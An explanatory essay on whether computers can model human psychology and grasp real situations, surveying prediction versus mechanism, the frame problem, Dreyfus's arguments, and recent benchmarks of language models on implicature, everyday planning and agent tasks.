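# Whether computers can model human psychology and understand real situations

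## What counts as a model of a mind and as understanding a situation

Computer models of human psychology are programs that predict, imitate or explain what people think and do. Psychologists have built such programs since the 1950s, but most current work uses language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of text. Companies use these models to build chatbots such as ChatGPT and agents that carry out tasks. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers disagree about whether a machine can grasp an open-ended real situation, including motives that the people in it do not state or do not know they have. They also disagree about whether enough data and computing power could produce a working model of the whole human psyche. Much of the disagreement comes from failing to distinguish between predicting behaviour, producing human-like behaviour, explaining behaviour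 and having a mind.

When a dinner guest glances at the clock and says "it's getting late", her words are about the time, but she usually means that she would like to go home. A good host fetches her coat, or urges her once to stay if guests in that house expect it. If the host says the same words, he probably wants everyone to leave. A guest with a long drive ahead who says it may be hoping for the spare bed.

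The philosopher H. P. Grice used the term "implicature" for what a speaker conveys without saying it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she answers "I have to work". Her answer doesn't mention the party, so Alan has to infer that she is not going. People constantly recognize implicatures, and the encyclopedia describes this recognition as commonly "automatic and effortless".

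A machine in the host's place would need to pick out the facts that bear on the remark (the hour, who lives here, the long drive) and ignore the many that don't. Philosophers and AI researchers call this the frame problem. The machine would also need some expectation of what guests usually want and why they avoid saying it outright. It would then have to act suitably, and adjust if the guest sat down again and held out her glass.

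### Understanding as an ability

Situated understanding is the ability to see what matters in a concrete, changing situation and to act suitably in it. An ability covers a range of cases. A host who rightly fetches one guest's coat when she mentions the time, but would do the same for anyone who mentioned it, including a child asking about bedtime, does not have this ability. A single failure also does not show that the ability is missing. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block distinguished a disposition, which is what a system will do given certain inputs, from a capacity, which is what it could do if its internal state were right. A clever person who plays dumb still has the capacity to answer well, and so does a chatbot instructed to answer literally, if it would answer well without that instruction.

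The definition leaves out conscious experience because a machine could read the guest correctly whether or not it feels anything. Why any physical process comes with experience is a separate problem. The definition also leaves out caring about the outcome, because a hotel porter who only wants his shift to end may catch hints that a devoted friend misses. Some philosophers think that nothing could acquire the ability without a body or something at stake, and John Searle used his Chinese room argument to try to show that running a program never amounts to understanding. A definition should not settle these questions in advance.

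### Three kinds of model

A predictive model forecasts what people will do, however it works internally. A participant simulator, run on its own, produces behaviour like that of human subjects. A mechanistic model has parts and steps that correspond to those that produce the behaviour in people.

Suppose a researcher records Maria's answers to a hundred survey questions in a table. If Maria answers the same questions two weeks later, the table will predict most of her answers, so it is a good predictive model for those hundred questions. It can't predict her answer to a new question, so it does not simulate her. It also has no part that corresponds to her remembering, weighing or wanting anything.

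Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, describe a model that predicts people's choices fairly well but simulates them badly. In the task, a participant repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. For fifty rounds, machine A pays out 80 per cent of the time and machine B 20 per cent; then the odds swap without warning. People stay with A until several rounds after the swap, then move to B. The model's only rule is to repeat the previous choice with high probability. Given the participant's real choices one round at a time, it predicts most of them correctly but misses the switch. When it has to build on its own choices instead, it tends to stay with A long after the odds have swapped, because its rule doesn't respond to winning or losing.

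The Rescorla–Wagner model, a standard model of learning, does better on this task. It keeps an estimate V of what each machine pays and corrects the estimate after each round:

V(new) = V(old) + α × (r − V(old))

Here r is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and α is the learning rate. With α at 0.5, an estimate of 0.5 rises to 0.75 after a win and drops to 0.375 if a loss follows. A run of losses on machine A lowers its estimate, and the model switches to machine B. Using the model also means claiming that people keep a running estimate and correct it in proportion to the error, which could be false even if every forecast were good.

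A mechanistic model can be right and still forecast poorly. A correct account of how Maria makes decisions will fail to predict her next one if it lacks the facts she is basing it on, such as a phone call she had this morning.

The advantage of a mechanistic model is that it rules some patterns out. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Not Even Wrong* about ACT-R and Soar, two long-established programs that model thought as a fixed set of interacting parts. They write that no serious theory of this kind allows memories of events to become easier to recall as time passes. A large statistical model could learn that pattern as easily as the real one if someone trained it on such data. A model without a mechanism can still be very useful. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence without modelling how the protein folds, and the title of Namazova and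 colleagues' paper refers to the hope of something similar for behaviour.

Block argued that a perfect simulator could lack the mechanism entirely. He enlarged the lookup table until it covered every possible hour-long conversation, which is possible in principle because only finitely many exchanges fit into an hour of typing. In his example, a huge team lists all the conversations in which one party replies sensibly, writing the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha might give. The machine searches the list for a conversation that begins with whatever the two parties have typed so far, and prints the next line. It could reply sensibly throughout any hour-long conversation, yet Block wrote that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it is produced. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, disputes this and argues that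 the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour, not in its processes.

Nobody could build the lookup table. Twenty words drawn from a vocabulary of ten thousand can form 10<sup>80</sup> strings, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, and even the tiny fraction that make sense would be too many to write down. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) argues, rightly I think, that the table must be exhaustive and not a vaguely imagined set of tricks. Block's point still holds in principle. In practice, though, a machine that copes with many situations nobody foresaw must be doing something other than retrieving stored answers, so new cases are much better evidence than familiar ones.

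### How a language model is made

Developers cut a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, often billions of them, to reduce a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. If the text runs "It's getting late, I should" and the next word is "go", the penalty is 0.69 if the network gave "go" a probability of 0.5, and 3.0 if it gave "go" a probability of 0.05.

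The result is a base model, which continues many kinds of text, from sermons to shopping lists. In post-training, developers turn it into a helpful assistant or a stronger reasoner by training it further on good answers and rewarding outputs that human raters or automatic checks score highly. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised set of data, such as records of psychology experiments. Prompting gives the model text to respond to without changing its internal numbers. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes how researchers prompt a model to stand in for survey participants by giving it a description of a person or group, a stimulus such as a short story, and a questionnaire to fill in.

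Training a network to predict text can give it information about psychology, because people write about what they want, fear and resent, and these feelings affect what they write next. A letter that opens "I'm not angry, I just thought you might have called" is unlikely to be cheerful throughout. A network that learns such patterns will predict the text better, so training favours learning them.

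There is direct evidence that a person's own words carry information about that person. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each and had a language model predict each person's answers to survey questions. In the study's current version, which uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the model matched 69.4 per cent of a person's answers when it had the interview and 60.4 per cent when it had only demographic facts. It still matched 68.7 per cent when the transcripts were reduced to bullet points, so most of the useful information lay in what people said rather than how they phrased it. Some of this information was indirect. For example, when a participant mentioned that she was enrolled in school, the model could infer that she probably had no supervisor at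 work.

Text also has gaps. Arai and Ren (2026), in *DRInQ*, a test of indirect questions, observe that people rarely write out the reasoning by which they combine social and contextual cues. Novelists do it more than most, but a transcript of the dinner party would record "it's getting late" and the sound of guests getting up, without the reasoning that connects them. Predicting text more accurately also does not automatically make a model more human. Psychologists use the same quantity, −log p, which they call surprisal, to predict how long readers will spend on a word, but Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, note that larger models do not necessarily predict reading times better.

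### Four claims and their evidence

People who say that computers can model human psychology may mean any of four things, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. machines can handle everyday situations;
2. machines can predict how groups of people behave;
3. machines can predict what a given individual will do;
4. machines can model the whole psyche, including motives, development and change.

Testing whether a computer can handle everyday situations requires keeping the words the same while changing the circumstances. Arai and Ren built such a test. In one item, a timid house guest says "Don't you feel cold?" to a host sitting beside an open, drafty window, and the correct interpretation among five options is "Please close the window". On 400 hard items, the best of twelve models, OpenAI's o3, chose the interpretation that people agreed on 67 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent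 for individual human annotators. In one typical error, an older sibling asks a younger one who is struggling with groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People interpreted this as an offer of help, but the model chose the interpretation that the older sibling was mocking the younger one's weakness.

That gap probably overstates the difference. The researchers chose the hard items partly because models and annotators disagreed on them, all twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, and the paper's introduction gives a higher best score, 76 per cent for GPT-4o. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) reports that some leading models approach human level on selected tests of this kind. Either way, picking a reading from a list is easier than acting as a host. Better evidence would come from situations that unfold over time, where the machine has to act and deal with the consequences.

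To show that it models a group, a computer has to forecast the group's averages, its spread and the effect of some treatment without access to the results. Park and colleagues ran five published experiments on both their participants and the simulations. The sizes of the simulated effects correlated strongly with the real ones (0.92 for the best-informed simulations), but the typical simulated effect was 4.9 times too large. Effect size here is the difference between two groups divided by the spread of answers within them. Simulated people are too similar to one another, which shrinks the divisor and explains part of the inflation. The correlation is also based on very few experiments.

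A model can predict individuals well and still predict groups badly, even though predicting individuals sounds harder. Suppose each of ten people has a 70 per cent chance of answering yes. A model that predicts yes for everyone will be right about seven of them on average, but it will forecast that 100 per cent of the group answers yes, when the expected share is 70 per cent.

### Test-retest consistency

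A forecast about one person should be judged against that person's test-retest consistency, which is how often they give the same answers when asked again later. Suppose Maria answers ten questions in March and gives the same answer to eight of them two weeks later. Her consistency is 80 per cent. A model that matches six of her March answers has a raw accuracy of 60 per cent. Dividing that by her consistency gives a normalised accuracy of 75 per cent.

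Readers easily confuse raw and normalised accuracy. An earlier version of the study by Park and colleagues became known for an accuracy of 85 per cent, which *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out was the normalised figure. In the current version, participants matched their own earlier answers to the General Social Survey, a widely used American questionnaire, 79.5 per cent of the time. The best simulation without special training, which drew on both interviews and other survey answers, matched 72.8 per cent. Dividing this by the participants' 79.5 per cent gives a normalised accuracy of about 92 per cent.

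Normalised scores make a model look better than it is, because they ignore how well one can predict answers while knowing nothing about the person. Giving every participant the sample's most common answer scored 59.3 per cent, which normalises to 75. The best simulation closed about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and the participants' own consistency. That fraction is a better measure for a model of a particular person, which researchers call a digital twin.

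A person's consistency is a benchmark for a model that predicts their answers, but the model can exceed it. Suppose Maria has a settled view on each of many yes-or-no questions but slips on one answer in ten, at random. Her answers on two occasions will agree when she slips on neither or on both, which happens with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A model that always gave her settled view would match 90 per cent of her answers, while her own earlier answers would match only 82 per cent.

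### What the whole psyche would require

Most people change little in two weeks, so even a perfect score on such a test would be weak evidence about development. The psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell set out twelve criteria for a theory of the mind. Some concern language and broad knowledge, while others require the system to learn from its environment, acquire abilities through development, arise through evolution and be realisable in a brain. *Centaur* (2024), a preprint on a language model fine-tuned on people's choices in experiments, claimed that the model meets most of the twelve. Orr and colleagues objected that the finished model no longer learns, although the process that produced it does. Their objection applies to this model but does not rule out another program that keeps learning, and they grant that the underlying network can.

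To get evidence for a model of the whole psyche, researchers would have to record its forecasts of how a bereavement, a new job or a course of therapy would change people, then follow those people for years. Forecasts alone will not show that the model is mechanistic. Shah and colleagues recommend comparing versions of a model with and without a given component to find out which components a human-like result depends on. For a motive such as jealousy, researchers would need to find something in the model that plays the same role as jealousy, weaken it, and see the model's behaviour change as a person's does when their jealousy fades.

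## Telling what matters in a situation

The host who hears "it's getting late" has to pick a few relevant facts out of thousands. AI researchers first ran into this difficulty with much simpler actions. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described actions in formal logic so that a program could prove in advance that a plan would work. One plan was to look up someone's number in the telephone book and dial it. The proof failed because their rules did not imply that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking in the book. They could add a statement that the person does, but then they would need similar statements for every other action. They called this the frame problem.

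### What an action leaves unchanged

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Frame Problem* works through a small case with two rules:

- after Paint(x, c), the colour of x is c;
- after Move(x, p), the position of x is p.

Object A is red and in the house. A program paints it blue, then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that A is now blue and in the garden, but the program's rules for painting and moving establish only its position, because they don't rule out that moving a thing changes its colour. The programmer has to add "frame axioms", which state that moving doesn't change colour and painting doesn't change position. With M actions and N properties, this takes almost M × N axioms, since most actions leave most properties unchanged. A household robot with 100 actions and 500 properties would need nearly 50,000.

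A single default could replace them all: an action changes nothing unless there is reason to think it does. Classical logic can't express such a default, because adding a premise to a classical argument never removes a conclusion. A conclusion drawn by default has to be withdrawn when there is an exception, for example when someone moves the object into a pot of paint. Logicians therefore developed "non-monotonic" systems, in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion. Developing them took a lot of work, but the encyclopedia now describes the technical problem as "more-or-less solved".

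### The robot and the bomb

Philosophers use the same term for a wider problem. Daniel Dennett introduced it in *Cognitive Wheels* with a story about three robots. Each learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb.

The first robot, R1, finds the key and sees the battery on a wagon. It works out that pulling the wagon will bring the battery out, so it pulls the wagon. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 has this fact in its memory but never concludes that the bomb will come along.

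Its successor, R1D1, deduces the side effects of a plan before acting. It proves that pulling the wagon out won't change the colour of the walls. The bomb goes off as the robot is starting to prove that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels.

The designers then give R2D1 a way to label each implication as relevant or irrelevant. R2D1 sits outside the door, adding thousands of irrelevant implications to a list of things to ignore, until its bomb goes off too.

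R2D1 takes as long to sort the implications as it would to think about them. It needs a way to ignore most of what it knows without examining it first. More knowledge would not help. Dennett imagines giving R1D1 the exact probability of everything, such as 0.997 that the bomb stays on the wagon and 0.999996 that the room contains no live elephants. The robot would still have to find the fact about the bomb among all the others before time ran out.

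Labelling facts in advance fails too, because relevance depends on the task. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, the relevant fact is that it can now fill the cup if it is making tea, or that a patch of shelf is now bare if it is cleaning the cupboard. The philosopher Jerry Fodor went further and held that any belief may turn out to be relevant to any other. The lecture notes *Dreyfus Class Presentation 1/26/98* (1998) give the example of betting on a horse race, where the jockey's record matters and the goldenrod growing beside the track doesn't, unless the jockey is allergic to it.

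Fodor saw the problem of telling what matters in a situation as a fundamental barrier to explaining belief as computation. He asked how a program could work out what it needed to think about. A search engine doesn't solve this problem. It can quickly find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but someone has to type in those two words first.

Some specialists think philosophers should have given their broader version of the frame problem another name. McCarthy, in *The Frame Problem Today* (1987), used the term only in its narrow sense. Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, called Fodor's version "the loosest and grandest reinterpretation of all", and Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, considered the philosophers' objections "merely superficially related" to the original. The two problems do differ, so the logicians' success with the narrow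 one doesn't solve R2D1's problem.

Another reply is that people also overlook things, so a machine needs only a rough and fallible filter. Dennett agreed that people plan badly and get by partly because they check their progress. Fodor answered that even a rough filter has to let the right things through most of the time, and that nobody had explained how it would.

### Dreyfus's regress of rules

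The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus turned this difficulty into an argument that AI as researchers then practised it could not succeed. The version in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), which draws on Wittgenstein, runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine's behaviour is either arbitrary or governed by rules.
2. To apply a rule in a real situation, the machine must recognise that the situation is one the rule covers. By premise 1, this takes another rule.
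3. The second rule needs a third, and so on without end, unless the series stops somewhere.
4. For people it stops where the meaning is obvious given what they are doing. A computer isn't doing anything in that sense, so for a computer it can stop only at data that mean the same in every context, like the holes in a punched card.
5. Human situations can't be fully broken down into data of that kind.
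6. So a computer cannot grasp a human situation.

Premises 1 to 3 concern only explicit rules, but premises 4 and 5 apply to every digital computer, because all of them take in data in discrete pieces, however they process it afterwards. Dreyfus acknowledged that fully refuting his opponents would require an argument for premise 5, which he discussed separately. His examples show why he found premise 5 plausible. People who have been discussing promising authors immediately understand "the idea is in the pen", but a program with rules about what fits inside pigpens, playpens and fountain pens can only reject the sentence or guess.

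Such examples show that one kind of program would fail, but not that every program must. Seymour Papert, a pioneer of AI, made this objection more harshly in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, accusing Dreyfus of treating his own inability to imagine an algorithm as evidence that none could exist.

Learned networks undermine the first three premises, as Dreyfus largely accepted. He and his brother Stuart observed that a programmer no longer needed a theory of a skill, only an algorithm that lets the computer acquire it. They saw a match with their own account of how people become experts. A network follows rules of arithmetic, but these apply to whatever numbers come in, so the machine needs no further rule for when to use them. In his introduction to *What Computers Still Can't Do*, a new edition of his earlier book, Dreyfus (1992) described the book as "a view of a bygone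 period of history". His later arguments rely more on bodily skill. For machines that work with text, the open question is whether a pattern of discrete tokens can carry enough of the context (premise 5).

### Writing common sense down

In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project that tested the older approach. He thought that programs lacked common sense because they lacked knowledge, and that people could type the knowledge in. Over several decades his team wrote millions of statements in a logical language, including that people stop buying things once they die. To handle context, they grouped the statements into "microtheories", so that "vampires exist" could hold in one and not in another. A program then had to select the right microtheory for each situation, which again required judging what was relevant.

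Cyc had some specialised uses but never became the general reasoner Lenat had hoped for. *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* contrasts the "huge resources" that went into it with "rather unimpressive results". The 1998 lecture notes add that Lenat tried to write explicit rules of relevance and failed after more than 1,000, but cite no source.

The project's disappointing result fits Dennett's diagnosis. R1 already had the bomb's location, and more facts would only have given R1D1 more to work through. But one project can't prove that the approach was impossible, since a better design might have worked.

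### A test made of pronouns

Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern set out a test of common sense in 2012 that did not depend on how a program worked inside. They called it the Winograd Schema Challenge, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who had used a similar example. Its best-known pair is:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

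"It" refers to the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. Grammar alone doesn't show which is meant, but anyone who knows how containers work can tell. Changing one word reverses the answer, so a program that always picks the first noun gets exactly half of the sentences right.

The best program in a 2016 contest scored 58 per cent, not far above chance. By 2019 a language model fine-tuned on tens of thousands of similar problems had reached about 90 per cent. Davis, Morgenstern and other researchers who reviewed this history did not conclude that machines now had common sense. Some of the sentences were easier than they looked. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired. A program can choose the roof because the words "roof" and "repaired" often occur together, without representing the accident. Word association helps less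 with the trophy sentence, but a high average score doesn't show how a program solved each problem.

### How a network weighs context

Most current language models use a mechanism called attention. For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers, known as a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the key of every token up to that point, which gives each of them a score s, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

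weight of token j = exp(s<sub>j</sub>) / Σ exp(s<sub>k</sub>)

It then adds up the values in proportion to these weights and uses the result to update its representation of the token.

Suppose someone writes "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 metres away. Should I walk or drive?" For simplicity, assume only three items count at the final step, with scores of 3 for "50", 1 for "wash" and 0 for "my". Their weights are then 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the distance gets most of the weight. If training had raised the score for "wash" to 4, its weight would be 0.72 and the weight of "50" would drop to 0.27. A real network performs many such operations in parallel and repeats them through many layers, so you can't tell from any single weight what an answer depends on.

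Attention makes the value of a piece of data depend on its context, contrary to the assertion in *What Computers Can't Do* that for a computer "every bit of data always has the same value". The token "pen" enters the network as the same numbers every time, but after a few layers its numbers depend on whether the surrounding words concern pigs or authors. The network weighs everything in the text, without frame axioms or a list of things to ignore. This takes a predictable amount of computation, which is manageable because the text is limited. Background knowledge, such as the fact that a car has to be at the car wash to get clean, is spread through the network's internal numbers, and the network doesn't search it fact by fact.

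This mechanism does not guarantee that the weights will be right. *ProRAC* (2025) found that language models make errors in reasoning about actions. These errors closely match the classical difficulties of working out what an action leaves unchanged, what it causes indirectly (the bomb on the wagon) and what it requires beforehand.

### The car wash

*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that a Mastodon user put the car wash question to Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral in February 2026, and that all four recommended walking. In a follow-up test of 53 models, only five answered correctly every time. *BrainBench* (2026) points out that a single question can't show how widespread such failures are.

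A correct answer to the car wash question is also ambiguous. A model that answers "drive" may have taken account of the car, or it may recommend driving whatever the errand. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, separate the two by removing the hidden requirement that the car be there. Someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash should walk. Dennett had proposed the same check for people, asking whether he would have made his midnight snack the same way if someone had told him that the turkey was poisoned.

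In their first experiment, Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly seven openly available models favoured walking. For comparison, they also asked about going to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. The preference for walking fell with distance along much the same curve in both cases, whereas models that treated the need for the car as decisive would have favoured driving to the car wash at every distance. The need for the car only lowered the curve, by between 2 and 10 units of log-odds depending on the model. A drop of 2 units divides the odds by about 7, so a model that favoured walking by 20 to 1 would still favour it by nearly 3 to 1. Six of the seven models recommended walking to the car wash at short range and switched to driving only at some point between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.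 The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, got the answer right because it had little preference for walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

The main test uses 100 pairs of everyday scenarios. In each pair, a small edit reverses what people would do. One edit replaces a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. The researchers scored ten models on selectivity, which is how often a model acts on a requirement when it applies minus how often the model acts on it when it doesn't apply. A perfect score is 1, and a model that responds the same way to both versions scores 0.

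| | Acts on the requirement when it applies | Acts on it when it doesn't apply | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

All ten models made the second kind of error, responding to a detail that didn't matter, more often than the first. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked fourth on selectivity, but would have ranked first if the test had left out the edited versions. The human score is somewhat inflated because the test includes only scenarios on which the raters largely agreed.

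The models still had the most difficulty with requirements that an object be present, which they acted on 73 per cent of the time, compared with at least 92 per cent for other kinds of requirement. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models recommended driving in only 46 per cent of answers on average.

### Distracting details and warnings

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice that a plan is impossible when the request includes numbers they could use for a calculation. For example, a user might want to fuel a battery-electric car at a petrol station, or carry water in a slotted spoon, and ask for help with the schedule or the cost. Of twelve models, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, noticing the problem in 54.8 per cent of 1,145 items. GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5 per cent, and eight models stayed below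 30. The researchers selected items that a strong model had failed and rewrote those that were too easy for it, so these results don't show how often models fail in everyday use.

The models did worse on items with more numbers, but irrelevant detail does not always do harm. When Li and colleagues added a clause about the couch's light grey cover, the models' choices hardly changed, perhaps because a colour does not look like something to calculate with, as a number in a planning question does.

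Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the necessary knowledge but fail to apply it. Their best evidence is that models often mentioned the obstacle and then helped anyway. GLM-5.1 did this on 44.0 per cent of the items and avoided the trap on 27.1 per cent. When the researchers took such cases from four models and asked only about the underlying fact, each model answered correctly more than 90 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems because they re-asked only cases in which the model had already mentioned the obstacle. Depending on the model, 29 to 60 per cent of responses never mentioned it, and in those cases the model may lack the knowledge.

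Wu and colleagues also report that a short instruction to check first whether a task is feasible greatly reduces the failures. Every plan in their test is impossible, though, so the result doesn't show whether the instruction would make models find fault with plans that work. Li and colleagues tried three comparable instructions on four models, using their pairs. Only one of the twelve combinations produced a statistically reliable gain, and it was small (0.04 for DeepSeek R1). A fourth instruction, to imagine that the most prominent object or place was unavailable, cut the same model's selectivity from 0.84 to 0.53. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes a fix that worked on the car-wash question every time in a ten-line prompt but at most 30 per cent of the time in a sixty-line one.

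### Solved, avoided or moved

Logicians have more or less solved the narrow frame problem, and language models avoid it because they don't deduce the effects of actions from axioms. The wide problem remains in a different form. Programmers no longer have to state what is relevant to what, but training has to produce a model that gives each consideration the right weight for the case at hand. When training fails to do this, the model answers promptly but gives too much weight to the distance and too little to the missing car, whereas Dennett's robots froze or explored endless implications.

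DeepSeek V4 Pro's score suggests that the best models can come close to people on short written scenarios with two options, and developers have released stronger models since. But the person who writes such a scenario has already left out most of what doesn't matter. The car-wash question is three sentences long and nearly everything in it bears on the answer, while the dinner host has to pick out what matters from everything in the room.

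Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines the frame problem as the difficulty of explaining how a system can, without magic, be sensitive to what is relevant in a given context. By that definition, even a model with a perfect score would still need explaining. Li and colleagues measured how the models' answers depend on distance and on the need for the car, but they did not identify the processes inside the networks that produce those answers.

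## Whether understanding needs a body and a stake in the world

Dreyfus accepted that learned networks avoid the regress of rules, but he did not think this would make them understand human situations. He thought people see what matters because they have trained their bodies by acting in the world, and because things can go well or badly for them. Other philosophers argue that a program only rearranges symbols, which mean something to its users but not to the program.

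The arguments from skill, stakes and grounding are separate, and a machine could meet the requirement set by one while failing another. For example, a robot may have deft hands but nothing to lose, and a chatbot trained only on text may give good advice about a dinner even though it could never attend one.

### Expertise as trained bodily response

Dreyfus built the argument from skill on the work of two earlier philosophers. Martin Heidegger observed that a carpenter absorbed in hammering does not think about the hammer, and notices its weight only when it is too heavy for the job. Maurice Merleau-Ponty observed that people looking at a painting move to the distance from which they see it best, without working out what that distance is. In both cases, Dreyfus argued, the body responds to the situation without any inner description of it. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

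1. People who are expert at something, including everyday activities such as conversation, respond directly to the situation and do not reason from a description of it.
2. They learn to do this by acting with a human body, which affects which situations seem alike to them.
3. A learner without such a body would treat different situations as alike, and so would carry the wrong lessons from one to the next.
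4. So a machine without a body much like ours will not respond to human situations as people do.

The Dreyfus brothers supported premise 1 with a chess experiment. Julio Kaplan, an international master, played at five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard at about one a second. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This rules out conscious calculation, but a network can also respond at once. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, trained a network that picks its move without looking ahead. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people.

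Premise 3 does not account for the fact that people write down which situations they find alike. A network trained on their writing may learn these similarities second-hand, as some people do. The neurologist Oliver Sacks described Madeleine, a woman of sixty who was born blind with cerebral palsy and had never learned to use her hands. She spoke fluently about a world she knew largely from books that others had read to her. The sociologist Harry Collins cited her case against Dreyfus, who replied that her body still had a front and a back, could move, and could get hungry. Her case shows that a person can understand the world without most bodily skills, but not that a mind could understand it without a body.

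Collins later tested himself. He had spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves but had not done their work himself. In 2006, nine researchers in the field compared his written answers to technical questions with those of a physicist. Seven could not tell which answers were his, and two chose Collins as the physicist. Talking to experts had given him much of their judgement, though it would not have taught him to align a detector's mirrors.

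### Plans and photocopiers

In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, studied how first-time users made copies on a machine with a built-in help system. She filmed them working in pairs. The system inferred the users' plan from the job they had selected and displayed instructions one step at a time. Suchman then set out each session in columns, separating what the machine could detect, such as a button press, from what only someone in the room could see and hear.

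Many difficulties arose from the gap between those columns. When an instruction appeared a second time, users could not tell whether to repeat the step for the next page or had made a mistake. Someone standing beside them would have heard their confusion and explained, but the copier detected only buttons, covers and paper. Even Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, struggles with a copier in an earlier film from Suchman's research.

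Suchman concluded that a plan helps people act but does not determine what they do. A canoeist may decide above the rapids to keep left and pass between two rocks. Once in the rapids, she responds to the current, and the plan has served its purpose if it brought her to a good starting position.

The study shows that following a plan is not enough, but not that a machine needs a body. The copier could detect almost nothing its users did or said, and a machine that could listen to them might have helped. Suchman's work predicts problems for any machine that carries out a plan without detecting changes in the situation.

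XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests this in office work. It gives AI agents 108 tasks on a computer desktop. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent must file an expenses claim by finding the employee's details in an old report and matching receipts to bank charges. A new email changes the claim while the agent is working, and the agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user. Unlike a written question, such a task requires the agent to find the relevant facts itself and keep checking that they still hold.

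In the original tests, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6 per cent of the tasks and averaged 54.8 per cent of the marks. The agents could operate the software, but they lost track of constraints, missed new messages and guessed when they should have asked. Strict marking explains part of the low completion rate. The average task has about 27 checkpoints, and an agent with an independent 95 per cent chance of passing each one would complete only about a quarter of such tasks (0.95<sup>27</sup> ≈ 0.25).

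Newer models do better. Steel.dev, a website that tracks benchmark results, lists a completion rate of 31.4 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in a run by Snorkel AI, which helped create the test. It lists 41.7 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1, but Anthropic ran that test itself and modified the tasks and the marking. These differences make the size of the improvement uncertain. But the newer agents have no bodies either, so at least some of the earlier failures had another cause.

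### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) tests whether a machine can learn how to act in a world it has never seen. Each game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or select a cell, but nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to learn this by acting. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, so knowledge from text is little help.

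The score for each completed level depends on how many actions the machine takes (a) compared with a typical successful human player (h):

level score = (h/a)²

A machine that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 gets 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 gets 1 per cent. Scores are capped slightly above human level, and later levels count for more. The foundation describes the games as fully solvable by people, which means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it.

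When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. Six months later, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the Standard set-up and 99.9 per cent in the Provider Adapter set-up. In the Standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter set-up also preserves its hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. In that set-up, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even at its lowest reasoning setting.

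Comparisons between models have to use the same set-up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, scored with the Standard set-up. With the same set-up, the improvement was from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar gain for Sol when its reasoning was preserved, so a lack of memory had also lowered its score. One reason to take the higher scores seriously is that human players keep their train of thought between moves. ARC Prize nevertheless expects a truly general system to cope with the Standard set-up.

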